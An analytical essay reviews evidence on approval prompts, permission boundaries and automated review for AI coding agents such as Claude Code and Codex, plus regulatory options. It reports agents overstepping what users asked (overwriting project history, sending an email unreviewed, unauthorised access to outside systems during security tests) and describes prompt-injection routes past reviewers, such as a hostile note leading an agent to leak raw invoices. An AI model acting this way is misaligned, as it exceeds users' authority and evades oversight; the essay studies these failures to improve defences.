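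Anthropic sees these trends as a change in how people supervise, since someone who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. Beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this account, since in 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is hard to do without following the work.

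Learning isn't the only possible explanation. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt the agent, so some of the extra interruptions may have replaced refusals. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start, while people who had bad experiences may have given up. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to see whether individuals changed.

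The figures also don't show whether users stepped in soon enough. Most work in Claude Code is software, which a developer can test before release, but a user who interrupts an agent just after it sends an email is too late to stop the email.

Anthropic claims that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It bases this partly on the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile turn length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It grew steadily across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

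If the overhang is real, people delegate less than agents can handle, and a good permission boundary might lead them to delegate more. But the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, perhaps because most tasks are small, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The gap exists partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

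### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic believes that many people approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve requests inattentively. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the requests it reviews, a rate that boredom can't explain. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do read some of what they are shown. But people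 can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Many people take steps to avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered every program in a language such as Python. This is close to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

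Approval prompts can therefore increase the access people give an agent, by annoying them until they turn the prompts off. Nobody knows how many of these users would have bypassed the checks anyway. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

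### How many dangerous actions people catch

Anthropic also tested how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Automated review blocked the command | Automated review allowed it |
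|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that ran a command only if both agreed would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added almost nothing.

However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had nothing at stake. They worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a tester who saw a command to delete a database could reasonably assume the database didn't matter. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, and presumably concentrated on the coding. A developer guarding a company's live database would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody has measured how much more.

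The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but it may partly reflect a larger share of fast clickers in the later group, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

People catch more problems when the permission prompt gives them the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a prompt that shows only the next step doesn't reveal that the file contains raw invoices. In the paper's experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt.

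| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

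The best prompt more than halved the harmful approvals but took twice as long to answer. The last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could easily be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

Even with the plainest prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the testers' rate. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use, so Anthropic's test was more realistic in that respect. Detailed prompts are also impractical if they come too often, since fifty of them at 33 seconds each would take nearly half an hour.

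### Automated review on real work

Automated review does somewhat worse on real mistakes than on the testers' commands. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude Code had tried to go beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

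In some of the 52 cases, an employee had already caught and refused the action. Anthropic concedes that automated review is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

The reviewer rarely interferes with legitimate work. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, and after a block the agent usually finds another way to continue. Trębacz and colleagues report that with OpenAI's version, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. They also report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of simulated cases in which the agent went too far and 99.3% of simulated attacks that tried to make the agent run hostile code or leak data.

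Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety system had flagged and whose users had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

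These rates cover only flagged sessions, so they can differ between groups even when harm is equally common in both. Suppose two groups of 10,000 sessions each include ten harmful ones, all of which the system flags. If it flags 160 sessions in the first group and 420 in the second, the harm rates among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%. The system could flag more sessions in one group if, for example, a blocked action made it more likely to flag a session.

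Users also choose which mode to work in, and may save manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses automated review but checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people behave this way, manual approval will look more dangerous than it is.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models under automated review. However, fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against Claude models running without permission checks, so the test shows that the models resist these attacks but shows little about what the reviewer adds. Apollo Research found more weaknesses when it aimed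 synthetic attacks at the reviewer itself, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands got through. An agent can try again after a block, and Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same action are probably not independent, so the real figure is likely lower.

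Willison also wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results, and suggests an attack that automated review might not stop. In this attack, the instructions for a third-party software package include a command to fetch some files before running the tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. The command looks like ordinary setup to a reviewer. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This is an argument for permission boundaries, since they can keep secrets out of a malicious program's reach.

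### Whether automated review increases output

At companies on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans, developers who use automated review ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an agent that an engineer started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

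An agent that waits for approval can't work overnight, so automated review likely increases output. But the 25% figure probably overstates the effect, because developers with more work for agents had more reason to adopt automated review. Pull requests also vary in size and value, and someone still has to review them. Anthropic chose to feature Vorwerck's customers.

Anthropic's rollout of automated review could provide a better test. On 14 August 2026, the company began making it the default on some plans, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. If output had been growing at a similar rate in both groups before then, a larger increase afterwards on the plans with the new default would suggest that automated review caused the difference.

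### When people write their own rules

Standing rules seem like a way to avoid both constant prompts and reliance on a model's judgement. Yan tested them in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions to manage their email and prepare for a trip. Eleven actions were necessary. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

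One group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including every one that overreached, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
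|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the necessary actions. Writing rules reduced prompts by about 40% compared with deciding on every action, but it didn't reliably save time.

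Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules led to 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 of them (66.8%). The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without requiring another decision, but they also blocked 11 necessary actions. The agent never needed private information, so "never" rules for it would not have blocked any necessary actions, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". This was reasonable, because they couldn't have known what the agent would need when they wrote the rule.

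They blocked less overreach than the people who saw every action because of how they answered the prompts. If they had approved overreach at that group's 40.3% rate, they would have blocked about 61% of it, and the two groups would have been almost equal.

Yan's experiment doesn't show why they approved more. One possible reason is the control paradox, in which control over one decision makes people less careful about the rest. But the results don't show that a feeling of control was the cause, because people in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them. People who cared most about an action may also have banned it, leaving more relaxed participants to answer the prompts. This can't explain the 20.1-point gap, which includes the actions that the "never" rules blocked. Some people may have assumed that any action that reached them had already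 passed a check.

Yan assigned only the first round of participants to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. The gap was 25.0 points among the 94 first-round participants, so the later recruits did not create it, although only 16 of those 94 had written rules. The agent also had no access to anyone's real money or messages. The four categories were very broad, and people might find it easier to commit to a narrower rule, such as a maximum price or a list of approved recipients.

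The automated reviewer in this experiment could refer an action to the user but could not block it. It correctly flagged all seven overreach actions, but users approved them 46.1% of the time. If it had blocked every action it doubted, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

### Sharing too much and regretting it

People also share more data with agents than a task requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share. The researchers warned them that the assistant might request data it didn't need, but all but 3.0% shared some unneeded data. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised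 that it wasn't. Some were too cautious in other cases. For example, they withheld a child's name in 65.1% of the requests for one.

Mistakes by the assistant made some people more careful. The proportion of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% when the assistant requested only necessary data to 25.6% when it also requested unneeded data. Only five of the 20 questions contained such mistakes, so part of the rise may reflect fewer chances to choose "always share". The people who still granted automatic access granted about as much as before.

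Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts each person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It could spare users many prompts, but it learns from people who share too much, so even perfect predictions would repeat their mistakes. Past approvals may not reflect a lasting preference either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and warned that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue.

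The choices in Wu and colleagues' study had no consequences, and people may feel differently when they watch an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented files and a test email account. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part. Their average rating of how much they wanted the agent to seek approval was 4.65 out of 5 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others.

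Most students thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told OpenClaw to send the email but thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which the agent does the job competently but takes a step the user would have wanted to authorise.

The students did not want approval prompts for everything. Demand for approval was lowest for the highest-stakes task, finding the right version of an assignment to submit, probably because the student could check the answer before submitting anything. People seem to worry more about an action that reaches someone else and can't be undone, although the tasks differed in other ways too. The students agreed fairly strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use such an agent in future if it had the right safeguards. This was a stated intention, and the study did not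 compare safeguards.

### Which designs raise delegation and which raise protection

No study compares all the designs on the same people and tasks. The figures below come from different settings, so their ranking is only approximate.

| Design | Work delegated | Harmful actions stopped | Legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | Little unattended work, unless users turn the prompts off | From 13.6% among the paid testers to 75.8% among volunteers with the best prompt | 86% to 94% in the experiments, but slowly |
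| Rules that mostly say "ask" | Fewer prompts, but no reliable saving of time | 39.6% in Yan's experiment | Nearly all |
| Rules that say "never" | Not measured | All actions that the rule covers | Less, if the rule is too broad |
| Automated review | Much longer unattended runs, and probably more output | From 83% of real cases of going too far to 99% of some simulated attacks, in the companies' own tests | Over 99% of routine actions |
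| No checks | The longest unattended runs | None, unless the model itself refuses | No refusals |

Automated review has the best evidence of increasing delegation, at least as measured by how long agents work alone. It also protects users better than an inattentive human reviewer but perhaps worse than a careful one, so the case for it is weakest for people who read every permission prompt. For users who previously ran Claude Code with no checks, it adds protection and slightly reduces the agent's freedom.

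Approval prompts probably protect best when they are rare and cover actions that people care about. Some companies already combine them with the other designs. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set automated review not to approve messages to other people, the kind of action the students wanted to be prompted about. Engineers at Nuro use standing rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

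A permission boundary can make many approval decisions unnecessary. Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and ran without approval. An automated reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the sandbox, the company would have had to review far more actions or let them run unchecked. This suggests that boundaries help people delegate more, but OpenAI did not measure how much work its staff would have delegated without the sandbox.

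More delegation could still cancel the added protection. If Anthropic's figures applied to all work, a 25% increase in output combined with a fall in the harm rate from 6.3% to 2.4% would cut serious harm by about half. The amount of work would have to grow to about 2.6 times its original level to cancel that benefit. Claude's ninefold longer runs between interruptions don't show such growth, because they reflect only how often the agent stops. But people who trust automated review may also give agents riskier work, such as changes to live databases, and then a smaller increase in work would offset the lower harm rate.

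## What the evidence implies for AI developers and regulators

Suppose the company that supplies the refund shop's agent earns $1 for each action, a fee the shop's figures already include. If a cap appears to cut the expected loss from $6 to $2 while adding $1 of friction, the shop delegates 700 actions instead of 400, and the supplier earns an extra $300. The supplier earns this even if the agent can still refund an order twice, so it has no immediate reason to fix that flaw if doing so costs anything.

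An accurate check gives the supplier a reason to fix the flaw. A shop that knows about the flaw delegates only 500 actions, so fixing it is worth $200 to the supplier. Reputation can have a similar effect, since a shop that loses money may cancel. But this works slowly if failures are rare, and hardly at all if the losses fall on the shop's customers.

### How Anthropic changed its default

Anthropic's move to automated review in 2026 shows how these incentives can affect a product. Anthropic first made it the default for individual and team plans, but kept any default that a user or administrator had already chosen. It planned to switch enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider about a month later, once administrators had had time to review the change. Administrators can turn the mode off for a whole company.

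This order makes commercial sense because an enterprise administrator, unlike an individual customer, can cancel a contract that covers thousands of people. It may also make sense for safety, since people without a security team probably have the weakest rules of their own, and many had already turned off their permission prompts.

The pricing also encourages people to use the check. Each review uses extra tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, and Anthropic stopped charging for them on individual and team plans. In the shop model, a charge per action is friction that reduces delegation, and it also gives users a reason to switch the check off. Anthropic may recover the cost because customers who leave agents running for hours have more reason to buy a larger plan. Wider use of the check can therefore benefit Anthropic while protecting people who used to run Claude Code with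 no checks, but it may not make the few who read every prompt any safer.

In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps. But its published test results cover only Claude Code, where mistakes are often easier to correct than an email sent too soon.

OpenAI, by contrast, left automated review off by default in Codex, at least when Michael and Roesner tested it. This leaves the decision to users, but inattentive users approve prompts without reading them. OpenAI tells enterprises that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Even when a supplier runs the platform, the customer decides what authority to delegate and when to require approval. This division of labour is reasonable for a bank with a security department. A small shop will probably keep the default settings, and so be responsible for a decision that the supplier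 in effect made.

A disclosure can mislead buyers even when its figures are correct. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automated review, and none succeeded against three Claude models under auto mode. These results don't establish that Anthropic has the better reviewer, because with no checks at all, the rates were 19.03% for the OpenAI model and 0.09% for the Claude models. OpenAI's reviewer cut successful attacks by about 69%, while Anthropic's had almost none to stop. Buyers need figures with and without the control, and they need them updated often, since OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

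### Whether making agents deployable makes AI safer

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether developers should want boundaries to speed deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for its competitors. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that this strategy works far better if the company is at the frontier. If his argument applies to permissions, a developer whose agents are safe enough for a bank will win the bank's business, and competitors will then have to match its boundaries.

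Calvin listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to conflict with its stated concern about safety, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei called the first two ordinary business, said the company needed the flexibility the policy change gave it, and listed costly things the company had done for safety.

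Critics of this kind worry that permission boundaries lead to earlier use of systems whose main dangers the boundaries don't contain. A read-only scope stops an agent from deleting mail, but not from writing a misleading report for the person who reads its work or helping to train a more dangerous successor. Mowshowitz thinks people's view of Anthropic depends on whether they believe its methods can solve the problems ahead.

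A formal model helps to locate the disagreement. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider developers who compete to build a dangerous technology and divide their resources between safety and performance. Performance makes a developer more competitive, and safety determines the chance of a disaster. A developer's safety is

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is what it spends on safety, p is its performance, A is how productive safety spending is, and α is how quickly safety grows with that spending. The last term is the important one. If θ is zero, better performance has no effect on safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on it.

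If a new permission system doubles A, then according to the equation, developers can raise performance to at most 2^(1/θ) times its old level without becoming less safe than before.

| θ | Growth in performance that uses up the whole gain in safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | None does |
| 0.5 | Fourfold |
| 1 | Twofold |
| 2 | 41% |

The result therefore depends on θ and on how strongly competition pushes developers to spend their gains on performance. We can use the same equation to check whether revenue from deployment will pay for safety. If performance is proportional to the amount spent on it raised to the power β, a developer that doubles both its safety and performance budgets multiplies its safety by 2^(α − βθ), so growth makes it safer only if α is greater than βθ.

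Nobody has measured θ for AI agents, and it probably differs between harms. Gmail blocks deletions under a read-only scope however capable the agent is, so θ is close to zero for that harm. It could be large for harms outside the boundary, and a more capable agent is also better at finding flaws in the boundary. People who think mainly about deleted files and people who think mainly about loss of control could therefore both be right about the harms they have in mind.

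Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* is more optimistic. It argues that capability research lets a rushed but reasonable developer give up more usefulness for safety, because the system is more useful to begin with. But the same developer would presumably trade part of any gain in safety for more usefulness, which is the rebound again. Redwood Research also accepts that the model fits some situations badly, because a safety measure's political feasibility may not be determined by how much usefulness is lost.

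The speed of AI development may matter more than either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If they keep racing but must put 25% of their computing power into safety rather than 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

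These results come from a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from another group's worked example, and delay helps because Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up over time. Without that assumption, going slower could mean more months of exposure. The model also excludes customer revenue from what developers compete for, so it can't show whether selling safer agents speeds up the race. Its narrower implication is that if the gain from being first drives developers, safety measures that don't reduce that gain may achieve much less than a limit on speed. Gan makes this criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

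### What outside reviewers could check

If developers gain from appearing safe, someone else has to check that they are. The most thorough public attempts so far are METR's reviews of Anthropic. They concern catastrophic risk rather than deleted email, but the agents' permissions are part of the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers sandboxes and blocking classifiers for the company's internal agents. It also argues that customers' use is less likely than Anthropic's own to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals nobody intended. The permissions that matter most for this risk are therefore those of Anthropic's internal agents, which customers don't see.

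In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or training to prevent the harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, this assurance will no longer hold as models improve.

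The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they kept their conclusions. METR had more access for two studies it published in November. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

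METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This rule is useful because readers at least learn how much of a conclusion they have to take on trust. METR (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic in May, finding that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access when they took part in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

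A customer who reads that METR considers the risk low still needs a different audit to find out whether an inbox agent can delete a lease.

### Four instruments for regulators

Regulators can require human approval, set technical standards, require independent audits, or hold someone liable for harm agents cause. Each option mainly addresses a different premise of the argument that permission boundaries speed deployment safely.

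| Instrument | Premise it mainly affects | Current example | Does the example cover agents' permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Friction is smaller than the gain | EU AI Act's human oversight duty | Indirectly, and only in high-risk systems |
| Standards for identity and authorisation | Boundaries remove needless access | NIST's work on agents | Yes, but it is voluntary and unfinished |
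| Independent audit | Buyers can see a boundary and respond to it | Illinois's SB 315 | Probably only where a large developer's safety framework relies on them |
| Liability or insurance | Users don't expand delegation enough to undo the protection | Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Yes, but it creates no new liability |

None of the four makes fear of loss a bigger obstacle to deployment, except liability, which gives companies more to fear.

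### Approval by a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system's output and stop the system, and the design must help them avoid trusting it too readily. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

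An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that tidies an inbox would not. The article doesn't mention credentials or scopes, but a company could use a permission boundary to meet part of the duty. The article doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

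A stricter law could require people to approve every action, but this would take a lot of time if they read what they approved. The most effective prompt in the volunteers' experiment took 33 seconds to answer. At that rate, someone would need about 92 hours to review the 10,000 Codex actions that OpenAI described, but under seven hours to review the 720 that fell outside the sandbox. Requiring approval only for actions that cross a boundary would take far less time and tire people less.

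An approval rule limits total delegation, because a company can't approve more actions than its staff have time for, but staff can get round that limit by reading less before they approve. The rule is also hardest on small firms. A bank can hire reviewers, but the owner of a one-person business would have to approve everything, and an agent that needs the owner's attention all day saves little. Compulsory privacy rules without funding slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic records, and a universal approval rule could likewise slow adoption by companies that were never worried about agents.

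### Standards for identity and authorisation

A developer can request a narrow permission only if the service offers one, so technical standards mainly affect whether boundaries remove needless access. Standards could also reduce friction by letting an administrator set the same limit the same way across many services.

NIST is working on identity and authorisation for agents. ExecutiveGov reports that in early 2026 NIST asked for comments on a concept paper about how existing identity standards and access controls should apply to agents. The law firm Pillsbury describes sessions in which NIST planned to hear from finance, health care and education about obstacles to deploying them. A series of posts followed. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and observed that companies and customers were already deploying them rapidly.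 If so, standards may do more to limit agents already in use than to persuade anyone to start using them. In October, Booth (2026) added design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Buyers can't yet ask suppliers to prove compliance with these principles the way they could with a finished standard.

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't by itself reduce its access. A service that can tell an agent from its owner can log their actions separately and cut off one without the other, but it may still let the agent do everything the owner can. Protecting credentials doesn't reduce the agent's access either. In September NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse by attackers. Such measures could help prevent thefts like the one from Salesloft, but they wouldn't keep an agent from misusing a token its owner gave it.

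The main objection to a standard is that companies can meet it without narrowing agents' permissions. For example, an MCP server can use OAuth but have only one scope. To prevent this, the standard would have to specify separate permissions for particular effects, such as deleting data or sending messages, and services would have to pay to redesign their software.

Compliance costs could hurt small developers, and platforms could then use the standard as a reason to keep them out. Zhang and Xu's compromise addresses this exclusion by requiring platforms to admit any agent that meets the requirements. Free software and safe defaults on hosting platforms would reduce compliance costs, as Smithery's built-in login seems to have done.

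### Independent audit

Audits could help buyers tell a working boundary from one that only looks good. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

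The law covers how the largest developers manage the most serious risks. An auditor would presumably examine agents' permissions where a developer's safety framework relies on them, as Anthropic's risk report partly does, but would not examine the permissions that a shop or hospital chooses for its agents. The law will therefore do little for someone buying an agent to manage their inbox. An audit for that buyer would be more like Michael and Roesner's test, in which a setting marked "Needs approval" let an email draft through.

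Audits go out of date quickly because suppliers change their products every few weeks. They can also lead buyers to delegate too much to agents if buyers take "audited" to mean "safe". Illinois exempts small developers, but customers may then prefer large ones because they have been audited. Auditing shared components only once would help limit the cost. If an auditor has checked that Gmail enforces its permission scopes, a small developer who relies on them shouldn't have to pay for the same test again.

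### Liability and insurance

Liability helps keep a rebound from undoing the protection, because it makes the person who chooses how much to delegate count the harm to others. In the earlier example, a shop's agent sometimes sends one customer's details to another, at an expected cost to customers of $3 per action. With a cap that reduces the shop's own expected loss to $6 per action, the shop delegates 400 actions and its customers' expected loss is $1,200. If the shop has to compensate them, its expected cost rises to $9 per action and it delegates only 100 actions.

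Liability also gives the shop a reason to protect its customers. Suppose a second control would cut their expected loss from $3 to $1 and add 50 cents of friction. Without liability, the control would cost the shop $187.50 in lost gains, so the shop would refuse it. With liability, the control would let the shop delegate 250 actions instead of 100 and would raise its net gain by $262.50. In this case, a boundary speeds deployment because the law makes the shop pay for customer losses that the boundary would prevent.

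Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, covers permissions more directly than the European or Illinois laws do. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data agents can access and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It also states that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. But the framework is voluntary, so a harmed customer would still have to rely on ordinary law.

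The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further in one respect. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to property and the destruction of private data, so someone whose lease was lost because of a defective agent might have a case. A business that lost its own records could not claim, and neither could someone whose details were only leaked, unless the leak caused a recognised harm such as a psychological injury. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is also exempt. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defects but does not make users liable for delegating too much.

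Someone with no connection to the agent may be in the weakest position. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that US safety guidance leaves victims exposed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) does include coordinating with affected parties, but all ten of its practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

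The practical objection to liability is that victims have to find out what happened and prove who caused it. A leak might be due to the model, the shop's settings or an attacker, and the people the victim would sue hold the logs. The threat of a lawsuit also has little effect on a small firm that cannot pay for a large loss.

Compulsory insurance would make sure there was money for victims. In the shop model, a flat annual premium is a one-off cost, so it doesn't affect how much an owner who stays in business delegates. A premium that rises with the number of actions and falls with better boundaries would affect both how much owners delegate and how good they make their boundaries. Insurers would need good data on agents' failures to set such a premium, and until they have it, they may charge cautious small firms as much as careless ones.

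### Testing enforcement instead of looking for a prompt

Regulators have to decide what counts as compliance, whichever instrument they use. They can easily check that a control exists, but that proves very little about whether it works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, so people were relying on a limit that nothing enforced. Trying to load an outside web page before each test would probably have revealed the mistake.

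An inspector can test a customer's agent in much the same way, by having it try to delete a dummy message or exceed a spending cap. The inspector should then check the mailbox or account directly, since the agent's report may be wrong. OpenAI similarly recommends that its customers trace a hostile instruction through to the affected system and confirm that the boundary limits the result.

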